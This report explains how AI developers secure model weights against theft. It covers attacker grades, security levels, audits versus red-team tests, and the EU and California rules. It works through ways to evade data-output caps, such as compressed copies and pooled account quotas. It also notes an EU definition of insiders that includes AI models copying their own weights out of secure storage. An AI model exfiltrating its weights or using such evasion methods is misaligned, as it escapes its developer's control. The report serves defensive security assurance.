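# Combining control baselines with adversarial testing in security assurance for AI developers

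## What are control baselines and adversarial tests?

Control baselines and adversarial tests are two ways to assess how well an organisation protects something valuable. A control baseline is a list of security measures that the organisation must have in place, and an auditor checks whether it does. In an adversarial test, the organisation authorises skilled people to try to defeat its security and sees how far they get. Both practices are older than today's AI industry. For an AI developer, the asset that most needs protection is arguably its model weights.

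### Model weights and why their theft is permanent

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in files, which run to terabytes for the largest models. RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, singled weights out in *Securing AI Model Weights* because they combine nearly everything expensive about a model, including the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might infer it from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts a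 weight file, which gives "immediate, deployable capability", with a stolen training technique, which helps only someone who has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

Stealing weights means copying them, so the developer's own file stays in place and the theft may go unnoticed. The developer also cannot get the copy back. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which deliberately released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol "designed specifically to evade control by one party". A thief could do the same with a stolen model, and no court order would then reach every copy. When people run a model on their own machines, the developer cannot watch for misuse or close their accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves lack the reputational, legal and commercial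 reasons that developers have to deploy a model safely.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cited concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. In autumn 2026, Alper reported in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that US Representative Ro Khanna had asked five large AI companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach their weights. The thin public record offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

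### Five grades of attacker

A defence that stops a hobbyist may do nothing against an intelligence agency, so any claim that weights are "secure" needs to specify the attacker. RAND defined five grades of attacker for this purpose, based on operational capacity and labelled OC1 to OC5. The grades describe operations, so one actor can fall into more than one grade. For example, a capable hacker group falls into OC2 when it attacks at random or with little effort, and can reach OC3 when it tries hard.

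| Grade | Roughly comparable to | Budget, up to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; also insiders | $1 million | A world-renowned criminal hacking group |
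| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state resources | $10 million | A standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading cyber power ranks highest |

The top grade has a million times the budget of the bottom one. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. An insider, such as a senior researcher with a grievance, has far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but starts with access that the syndicate lacks. RAND still put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

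The scale is a simplification, as RAND acknowledges. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more about what attackers can do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5. The evidence is therefore weakest for the attackers who matter most in the national security argument. RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attackers of the grade with the same number.

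### Controls, baselines and audits

A control is a specific security measure, such as hardware keys for logging in, a locked server room or a limit on outgoing data. A control baseline is a list of controls that an organisation must meet. One of the widely used definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry for *baseline*, describes "predefined sets of controls specifically assembled to address the protection needs" of a group or organisation. For example, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out three security baselines, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. Organisations may tailor these baselines to their circumstances, so two organisations on the same baseline may run different controls.

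An audit checks whether the required controls are in place. Auditors read policies, interview staff, inspect settings and sample records, all without attacking anything. Different auditors can apply the same list of controls to different companies and get comparable results. A good list also helps companies learn from earlier breaches that they didn't suffer themselves.

But a system can still fail when its list of controls is complete. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue from experience in other fields that written standards alone cannot prevent failures. They cite the audit failures at Enron and WorldCom, the US nuclear regulator's move away from purely compliance-based inspection after the Three Mile Island accident, and the oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX. Several of these writers work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and auditing to AI developers,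 and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge that market. The historical cases can be checked without relying on Irregular, but they come from industries with decades of inspection experience, which AI security lacks.

### Kinds of adversarial test

The most familiar kind of adversarial test is the penetration test, an authorised search for exploitable flaws in a defined system over a limited time. One definition under NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes assessors as "typically working under specific constraints". NIST's catalogue of controls, as reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page, lists time, resources and skills among those constraints. A penetration test therefore measures a system's resistance to testers with a given amount of time, resources and skill.

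A red-team exercise is broader than a penetration test. The team imitates a particular adversary and pursues that adversary's goal by any permitted route. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attack under real-world conditions that assesses the security capability of a whole organisation. *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, a copy of NIST's text on myctrl.tools, adds that the attack may include deceiving staff and that the exercise examines the organisation's ability to mount effective defences. For example, a penetration tester might spend two weeks looking for flaws in the login system of the weight servers, with the security staff fully informed. A red team might spend three months trying to reach the weights without most of the staff knowing, so the developer also learns whether anyone notices and how they respond.

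Other tests are more specialised. An exfiltration test is an authorised attempt to move harmless stand-in data out of the environment that holds the weights. In a simulated insider exercise, the attacker starts with an employee's access or credentials. In threat-led testing, planners use intelligence about the attackers the organisation faces to design red-team exercises on live systems.

Control baselines and adversarial tests overlap. NIST's catalogue lists penetration testing and red-team exercises as controls, so a baseline can require a test. An auditor's tick against that item confirms that a test took place but gives little information about how hard the testers tried or what they found.

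All these activities are meant to provide assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a security claim is true. A developer may be secure but have no assurance if nobody has checked its security.

### Red-teaming a model is something else

Many readers will know "red-teaming" as the practice of coaxing a chatbot into harmful answers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the automated form, in which an attack model produces inputs, the target model responds and a judge model evaluates the responses. This testing examines the model's behaviour. The testers have the same access as any customer, and they succeed when the model produces something it should have refused.

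Infrastructure testing covers the developer's servers, suppliers, buildings and employees. The testers succeed when they show that someone could have taken a copy of the weights. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be stored on a badly guarded server, so a good score on tests of the model's behavior is no evidence that the infrastructure is secure.

There is some overlap. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes prompts that trigger the execution of code on the developer's systems, so a break-in can in principle start from a chat window. The catalogue also includes distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original's answers. Alper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Distillation imitates a model without copying its weight file, using answers obtained through the channel the developer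 built to provide them.

### One control, four questions

A developer could cap the amount of data that its weight servers send out each day. The weights are far larger than the text that customers receive, so a suitable cap could make theft very slow without disrupting ordinary business, which would give defenders time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a different technique with the same goal, intended to stretch covert theft "from minutes and hours to days and years".

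The cap should be written down, because an unwritten one tends to be lost when the engineer who set it changes jobs. An auditor can check this in an afternoon by reading the policy, which should name the limit, the servers it covers and the people who may raise it.

To check whether the cap is installed, the auditor compares the policy with the settings on the network equipment and reviews the record of changes. The auditor might find that the main cluster has the cap but a newer one, which a research team set up in a hurry, does not. RAND lists incorrect configuration among the routes to stolen weights, and an audit is well suited to catching it.

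It is harder to tell from documents and settings whether the cap works as specified. The setting may look correct while the counter resets each time the machine restarts, counts each connection separately, or records the excess without blocking it. To find out, someone has to send harmless data past the limit and see what happens. This is ordinary engineering and doesn't require simulating an attacker, but audits and adversarial tests can both easily omit it. An auditor who works from documents and settings will not see the fault, and a red team with an easier way in has no reason to test the cap, so a developer could pay for both and still not know whether its cap works.

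The last question is whether the cap stops someone determined to get around it, and answering that requires an attack. A patient thief could steal the weights even while the cap works as its designers specified, by staying under the limit for months. Another might persuade an administrator to raise the limit, look for a second copy of the weights on a machine the cap never covered, or bribe someone to carry out a disk. RAND's catalogue includes less secure copies, bribery and physical access.

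An attack test is also more conclusive when the testers succeed than when they fail. Getting round the cap proves that it can be done, while failing shows only that these testers did not manage it in the time and under the rules they were given. Five good testers working for six weeks fall short of RAND's description of an external OC3 operation, so their failure is very weak evidence that the cap would stop an OC5 operation.

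It also makes sense to check the baseline before running adversarial tests. Hiring a red team to defeat a cap that nobody installed wastes skilled people on a fault that an auditor would have found for much less money. Probably the simplest reason to pair the two is that checking the baseline catches the easily found failures, so the testers can look for ones that nobody thought to list.

### Weighting, judging and disclosure

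The first problem with combining the two methods is deciding how much each should count. Auditors might confirm every required control in the same month that a red team reaches the model weights. Or the red team might fail against a company that lacks a third of the required controls, and it would be hard to tell whether the defence was strong or the team was weak or unlucky. Gekker and colleagues observe that the field lacks consensus even on what to test, so there is no agreed way to weigh one kind of evidence against the other.

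Somebody also has to judge the results, including whether the testers were good enough and whether the rules restricted them too much. Gekker and colleagues name government regulators, contracted auditors, certification bodies and the developers themselves as possible users of assessment protocols. Each has an obvious weakness in expertise, independence or access. A RAND study of compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power and health care treats security requirements, the verification of compliance and enforcement as separate elements, and an AI regime need not give all three to one body.

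The most convincing evidence of security is also the most dangerous to disclose. A full account of how a red team got in, or nearly did, would persuade an outsider that the test was serious, but a thief could use it as a plan. RAND accepts that developers hold security information that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally", but insists that policymakers need to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security. One compromise is an attestation, a signed statement by the examiner that a test or audit took place and met stated terms, without the detailed findings. Outsiders then have to decide how much to trust the examiner.

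## How do RAND's security levels combine controls with attack tests?

Each of RAND's five security levels has an outcome, which is the grade of attacker to stop, and a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures RAND estimates a system needs to stop that attacker. Most of these measures are controls, but some are adversarial tests, which become more demanding with each level. A developer can therefore fall short of a level by lacking a listed measure, or by having them all and still failing to stop an attacker of that grade.

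### From attack routes to benchmarks

RAND's researchers worked from attacks to defences, starting by collecting the 38 ways to steal weights. They kept a route if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it was at an early stage but likely, or if several experts testified to real, unpublicised cases. They then asked the experts how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The experts saw draft scores, suggested changes and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of a number, so RAND calls the final scores a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

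Of the 32 experts, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Four more were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half of the panel had therefore worked at the kind of company the levels are meant to grade. They knew the systems first-hand, but many also had a stake in how much security counts as reasonable.

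Each score estimates how likely a single operation using a given route is to succeed against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them. Using the scores, RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Eight routes score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer needs the specific defences against them only at the top two levels. RAND then revised the lists with the experts to account for interactions between measures and the need for back-up defences.

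This method gives good reasons for including a measure but much weaker reasons for believing that the finished list works, because the scores describe attacks on a company with basic defences, not one that has installed everything at SL3 or SL4. The claim that the SL3 list stops OC3 attackers is based on expert judgement. A red-team exercise against a developer that had installed the whole list would provide more direct evidence.

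The outcomes are modest. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading cyber powers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their top-priority operations. A system that stops most operations may still be breached when attackers try repeatedly, as RAND notes about its own scores. For example, if a system stops 95 percent of OC4 operations and faces ten of them, each with an independent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent.

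### Testing at each level

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, so the tests accumulate. The table shows what each level adds under the heading "Security Assurance and Testing". The last column gives the number of independent security layers. A layer is independent if the developer believes it would hold even if every other defence failed.

| Level | Attackers to stop | Testing and assessment added | Independent layers |
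|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | The internal security team looks for flaws at least once a year | None listed |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | An accredited outside organisation reviews and penetration-tests the system; outsiders can report flaws through a bug-bounty programme, which pays for them | None listed |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ongoing penetration tests, including tests of buildings; red-teaming by a well-funded elite external team with access to design and code; tests of insider threats; a register of risks | Two |
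| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | Automated and manual attempts to steal the weights; research into attacks on the weight interfaces; red-teaming of physical security; experience of dealing with intelligence agencies; compliance with a US government baseline for cloud services | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those powers (OC5) | A proactive search for crucial unknown flaws | Eight |

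At SL1 the developer tests itself, and RAND accepts that the security team may be one person. At SL2 an accredited outside organisation must examine the system before the developer considers it secure. RAND requires this test but doesn't specify a result. It also lists some tests under other headings. For example, at SL2 the security team sends staff fake phishing messages, which RAND lists under personnel security.

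The change at SL3 is larger because the testers receive the system's design and source code. RAND tells developers to assume that attackers at this level have unexpected advantages. They may be insiders, know unreported flaws, or have studied the system for longer than its builders did. An outside team hired for a few weeks has none of these advantages, but giving it the code partly makes up for this. Without the code, the test mainly shows how well the system resists a poorly informed attacker.

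At SL4, testers try to steal the weights and also study the interfaces through which people and programs use them. RAND wants the security team to have specific experience with state attackers, who have methods that other attackers lack, and says this experience should shape the red-teaming. The same part of the SL4 list includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's high-impact baseline for cloud services, so both an audit and an attempted theft count towards SL4.

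SL5 adds only one entry on testing. This makes some sense, since no commercial tester could reproduce an OC5 operation. Much of what SL5 adds is meant to limit the developer's reliance on such a test. Outside production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, and engineers formally verify key hardware, meaning they prove mathematically that its design meets its specification.

A measure at SL3 shows how a control can pass an audit without achieving its intended outcome. At this level, not even authorised staff may read the weights directly. One alternative RAND permits is to let researchers run any code on a server that restricts its total output, for example to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. Another example RAND gives is a quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month, with a maximum of 50 accounts.

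For a model of one terabyte, a single researcher would need about 83 years to copy everything out. But RAND warns that a thief might take a compressed copy with only four bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits, the copy is 250 gigabytes, which one researcher could remove in about 21 years and somebody who controlled all 50 accounts could remove in five months. Together, the 50 quotas allow 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the model, compared with 1 percent in the other example. RAND does advise leaving a large margin when setting such limits. But an auditor who confirmed that every account had its 1-gigabyte quota would miss the problem, while a tester who asked what the accounts could do together would find it quickly.

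### Independent layers

A developer might combine a software interface that never releases the weights with a hardware limit on how much data can leave the room. A thief who found a flaw in the interface would still have to get terabytes past the limit. RAND calls for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises because state attackers may know of many unreported flaws, and a system that depends on any single product will eventually face an attacker who can defeat it.

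The benefit depends heavily on whether the layers are independent. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of defeating each layer. If the layers fail independently, the attacker's chance is one in 100 against two layers, one in 10,000 against four and one in 100 million against eight. A shared weakness invalidates this calculation. If one administrator can switch off every layer, and the attacker has a one in 50 chance of recruiting that administrator, the chance of theft is at least one in 50 however many layers there are.

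An ordinary red-team exercise is a poor way to find such weaknesses. If the first layer stops the team, the second goes untested, and the developer may rely for years on a second layer that doesn't work. To check that the layers are independent, testers have to attack each one separately, starting with the access an attacker would have after defeating all the others. It also seems right to count the fall of any one layer as a failure of the whole system, even if the weights were never in danger, because the developer claimed that every layer would hold alone. An SL5 developer would then have to pass all eight tests.

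RAND applies similar reasoning to categories of attack. Extra spending on software defences doesn't compensate for weak doors or staff who can be bribed, since each gives the attacker a separate path to the weights. This is a good reason to distrust any score based on the percentage of controls in place, because a developer with 95 percent of the SL3 controls may be nearly safe or very vulnerable, depending on which controls are missing.

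### How much authority the benchmarks have

RAND intends the benchmarks to inform security teams' decisions, not replace them, and describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". At SL3, it borrows measures from a US Department of Defense certification scheme for contractors, but says explicitly that it doesn't mean to imply the scheme's process for assessing compliance. The levels therefore have no official examiner or certificate. A developer that says it meets SL3 might mean that it has implemented the listed measures or that it believes it would stop an OC3 attacker, so an outsider needs to ask which.

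The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they differed only over details, some wanting slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, in which case the higher levels waste a great deal of money and researchers' time. Others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, which would mean that SL5 gives developers a false sense of security.

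Two of the disputes concern measures that testers could examine. Some experts insisted that developers must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL3 list allows 100 people to run code under an output limit, 50 to work with the weights on an isolated network and 20 to make copies. The experts also argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would reduce productivity very little, while others expected them to be ineffective and to obstruct legitimate work.

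The experts agreed more about which measures to list than about which ones contribute most to security. An auditor can report that four controls are missing, but has little basis in the benchmark for judging whether those four matter more than the 40 that are present. Attack tests can provide some of that information, since a successful attack shows which controls the testers had to defeat and which they could ignore.

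### The SL5 Standard

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to work out the details. Its members include security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's preliminary draft, version 0.1.

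The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds guidance and specific values for a particular use. This format saves organisations that already follow the catalogue from starting again, and it makes the additional requirements of SL5 easy to see. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

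In the design, the developer's most sensitive work takes place on a network with no outside connection. This network contains "Weight Enclaves", smaller zones that are each in a single building and hold the systems with direct access to the weights. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft "even if other security measures fail". The limit is an independent layer in RAND's sense. A fair test would give the testers full control of a computer inside the enclave and ask them to get stand-in data out faster than the limit allows.

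The overlay calls for testing, much of it aimed at hardware and code, and mostly to check whether a control works as specified. Thiergart and colleagues want organisations to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host computer can't read the chip's memory and that the chip rejects software without a valid signature. Suppliers' testing must look for counterfeit parts and check where components came from. All code must undergo testing suited to a nation-state threat and be cryptographically signed before it runs in a Weight Enclave.

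The NIST catalogue puts penetration tests and red-team exercises in its assessment family, which is not among the ten control families that have sections in the draft. Assessment has probably been left for later. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most controls from existing high-security baselines, and they plan to map it to Impact Level 6 in later versions. Impact Level 6 is the US defence department's level for cloud systems that hold secret information. But a team that can imitate a top-priority state operation also takes years to assemble, so there is a good case for treating it as a long-lead item, like buildings and chips.

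The draft also adapts US intelligence rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. Under its version, the developer's chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a facility passes. A company could approve its own building, so a pass is weak evidence to outsiders that the building is secure.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge problems they can't yet solve. They doubt that private employers can vet staff well enough without government help, and they say the best available methods for detecting hostile content in training data are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. Commercial threat models for current chips exclude physical attacks, and existing designs don't stop an attacker from leaking data by combining individually permitted operations. An organisation could follow the draft closely on these points and still be breached by an OC5 attacker,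 so an outsider could infer less from a completed checklist at SL5 than at the lower levels.

### Standards for AI data centres

Other organisations have examined where existing security standards fail to fit AI. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, finds that none of the widely used standards was designed for clusters that train frontier models. For example, they don't adequately cover the protection of checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model that training software saves regularly so that a long run can resume after a fault. Some monitoring tools that work in an office network may not keep up with the traffic between AI chips. The foundation concludes that developers must either treat these clusters as ordinary data centres or improvise controls, without a proven basis for assurance. Like the SL5 Task Force,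 it recommends an overlay on the NIST catalogue.

In July 2026, NIST released a draft of Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until 25 September. The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay. It divides the data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and examines each for threats that are new or more serious. The access zone, for instance, handles requests from outside users and exchanges data with external systems, which exposes it to more attacks than its counterpart in a supercomputer.

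RAND starts with an attacker and works out what would stop them. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson instead compares the security needs of one type of computer system with those of a similar type. This comparison should help engineers write better controls, but it doesn't establish how strong an attacker the resulting system can withstand.

The draft is also narrower in scope, leaving out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel, most of which NIST assigns to a related initiative. A developer that met every guideline for the computing environment would therefore have covered only some of the routes to its weights. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots", and they call for automated, real-time logging because AI systems and their data change so often.

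### A sprint with government attackers

None of these documents supplies a team that can attack like a leading intelligence agency. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, proposes that the White House coordinate a national effort on hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. As part of it, the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. They would exploit unreported software flaws, break into facilities and deceive staff, and some tests would start with an insider's credentials. Developers would have to fix critical findings quickly.

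Nevo argues that commercial penetration testers can't replicate these techniques. RAND's cost analysis supports this. A state that has already built its tools and infrastructure can launch one more operation for far less than they cost to develop. An agency team could therefore come much closer to an OC5 attack in three months than a commercial team with the same budget, though the agency team would still fall short of an operation that lasts for years.

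However, the agencies would have a reason to hold back their best attacks. RAND notes that using a flaw in widely used software risks exposing it, which would make it unavailable for other operations. An agency that demonstrated its best flaw to an AI developer would presumably have to let the developer fix it. If the agency withheld that flaw, the exercise would overstate the developer's security against a foreign service with an equally good one. The result would be hard to interpret unless the agency disclosed, at least to someone with clearance, how much of its capability it had used.

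Nevo expects market incentives to fall short, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft and loses ground to rivals if it alone invests heavily in security. He wants the country to have SL5 ready in case AI systems become important enough to need it, rather than asking developers to adopt it at once. Small pilot facilities would run finished models but not train new ones, and would let engineers test individual SL5 components before the government spent tens of billions of dollars on full-scale sites. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a similar aim for the SL5 Task Force, which is that developers should be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to.

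Holding SL5 in reserve avoids much of its daily burden, but it makes test results harder to apply to the developer's full operation. A successful test of a pilot facility shows that the design can work with that facility's staff and equipment, but not that a developer can install the same protection across a much larger operation in half a year. The developer would also be starting from a less secure system, and RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. A state could have entered the network or copied earlier checkpoints well before the switch to SL5, so the developer would need to search for existing intruders before moving its weights behind the new defences.

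## What do laws and codes of practice require?

Rules on AI security can require a developer to publish its security practices, to have adequate ones, or to let an independent auditor check them. None of these duties implies adversarial testing. A developer can publish a weak plan and pass an audit of that plan without anyone having tried to break in. The EU's Code of Practice does mention adversarial tests, but with qualifiers that weaken the duty. California and Illinois don't require such tests, and New York probably doesn't either.

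### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice, released in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the Act's obligations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool. A company that doesn't sign it must still satisfy the Act by other means.

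The rules on weight theft are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about five to 15 companies. They also warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

Commitment 6 of the chapter requires signatories to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure, from development until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. The exemption will therefore cover more models as freely available ones improve.

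### The attacker in the Security Goal

Each signatory must define a Security Goal, which names the attackers that its defences should stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. The glossary describes the outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

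This is almost the same as RAND's description of an OC3 attacker, and the chapter names RAND's report as guidance that signatories can compare their measures against. The minimum Security Goal is therefore close to the outcome RAND set for SL3.

Foreign intelligence services are not on the mandatory list, but a signatory must include them if it expects them, taking into account its models' current and likely future capabilities. A leading developer could hardly claim not to expect them, given how many operations RAND thinks the top cyber powers can run. But the glossary gives no team size or budget for a state attacker, so one developer might use "state actors" to mean a routine OC4 operation and another might use it to mean OC5.

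The chapter's definition of an insider covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who have joined the company, and AI models that copy their own weights out of secure storage. A full test of insider defences would therefore have to examine what a model could do from inside the developer's servers, as well as what staff could do.

### Controls and permitted substitutes

Appendix 4 of the chapter sets 25 security objectives and gives at least one measure for each. The first 18 objectives amount to a control baseline. The general measures include multi-factor login, email filtering and regular software updates. To protect model weights, signatories should keep a register of every device that stores a copy, encrypt stored copies, and restrict entry to data centres. They should also review any software that can reach the weights, and check at least every six months which people and programs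 have access. Measures against insiders include background checks for staff and isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

An auditor could check most of this from documents and settings. Some measures are precise, such as encryption with at least 256-bit security, but others omit the important number. For example, the chapter recommends limiting how fast data can leave the interfaces to the weights but doesn't specify a rate. A cap that let someone steal a whole model in a week would fit the wording as well as one that made the theft take a decade. The developer would still have to show that its cap helps to meet the Security Goal, so a very loose cap would be hard to defend. RAND's SL3 list, by contrast, gives examples of limits.

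Measure 6.2 allows signatories to replace any of the listed measures, for instance because their organisation or systems work differently. The replacement must achieve the same objective, and the signatory must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. For example, a signatory might replace a written policy on portable drives with computers that have no ports for them, which would probably be more secure. Signatories may also phase in their security measures as a model becomes more capable.

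The substitution rule applies to tests as well as controls, so a signatory may replace red-teaming with something else. The red-teaming is meant to validate how the company manages network and physical access, and to find gaps. A thorough audit arguably does some of both. However, the appendix also requires assurance that the company's measures meet its Security Goal, and reading policies can't show that those measures would stop ten professionals with a million euros. A signatory that replaced every simulated attack with an audit would therefore have a weak case. Automated attacks that run throughout the year might be a more defensible substitute.

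### How firm is the duty to test?

Appendix 4.5 contains the assurance measures. Three of its seven entries concern channels for reporting flaws, software that detects intruders, and a team that responds to alerts. The other four require some form of testing or review.

| Objective | Measure | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outside validation that security measures work | Regular external security reviews | "If internal expertise is inadequate", and "as appropriate" |
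| Validation of network and physical access management; finding gaps | Frequent red-teaming | "As appropriate" |
| Validation of network software | Bug-bounty programmes for systems that face the public | "As appropriate" |
| Validation of defences against insiders | Periodic personnel integrity testing | None |

"As appropriate" is stronger here than in ordinary English, because the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. So a developer that can't keep the risk of theft acceptable without red-teaming has to do it. The recitals add that appropriate measures will often have to at least match the state of the art.

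But the company makes the first judgement about what is necessary, and the chapter sets no minimum for the test. "Frequent" could mean every month or every year. The entry doesn't specify the team's size or independence, how long it works, or whether it sees the source code. It also doesn't require the team to try to reach the weights. RAND's SL3 list, which is aimed at nearly the same attacker, requires an outside team with access to the source code.

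The condition about internal expertise leaves a larger gap, because a company can decide for itself that its security team is expert enough to make external review unnecessary. The developers with the most valuable weights probably also have the best security staff, so they can most easily claim this exception. But they still have an interest in a favourable result, and people who missed a flaw when they designed a defence may miss it again when they test it.

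The chapter is much stricter about tests of model behaviour. Companies must normally use qualified outside evaluators in addition to their own staff. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. Evaluators must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

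A company must give the AI Office a justification if no outsider tests its model's behaviour, but it has no equivalent duty to explain why no outsider tested its servers. The chapter could have included a similar rule for infrastructure, requiring developers by default to use an outside red team with resources to match the attackers in their Security Goal. Such a rule would cost more and expose sensitive systems to more people, which may be why the chapter doesn't contain it.

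The requirement to test personnel integrity, meaning whether staff resist and report improper requests, has no qualifier of its own. Read literally, it is the strictest of the chapter's security testing requirements, although companies may still replace it under Measure 6.2.

### What the AI Office receives

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report sets out the Security Goal, every security measure, and how these measures meet the goal. The AI Office receives it without redactions unless national security law requires some. For their most capable models, signatories normally update the report at least every six months.

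The report must also include any available findings from external security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. It doesn't have to include findings from red-team exercises by the company's own staff, although the company must supply all relevant results from tests of model behaviour. A developer could therefore describe its defences at length without reporting how its own team got past them. That omission might make its explanation of how it meets the Security Goal seem incomplete, and the AI Office could ask for more. Signatories have to keep track of their measures and key decisions, and supply this information on request. An official could ask, for example, why a company considered one red-team exercise a year enough.

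The AI Office may also allow a company acting in good faith to send the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report filed instead doesn't have to describe security measures, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before officials read how the company protects it. The weights are exposed for even longer, because thieves can steal checkpoints during training. The AI Office should have seen the company's general security plans before release, since signatories must confirm a framework at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days of that.

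Reading these reports well takes expertise. The experts who led the drafting praised the AI Office's staff but thought the office needed many more people. They supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is a law whose main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. One subject is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

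The bill requires developers to publish their security practices but sets no standard that those practices must meet. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee likewise explained in its analysis that the bill simply requires developers to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

But the law also requires developers to keep the commitments they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to cap the data leaving its weight servers each day, but one cluster has no cap, the developer has broken the law even if nobody stole anything. A competitor that never promised a cap can omit it without breaking the law.

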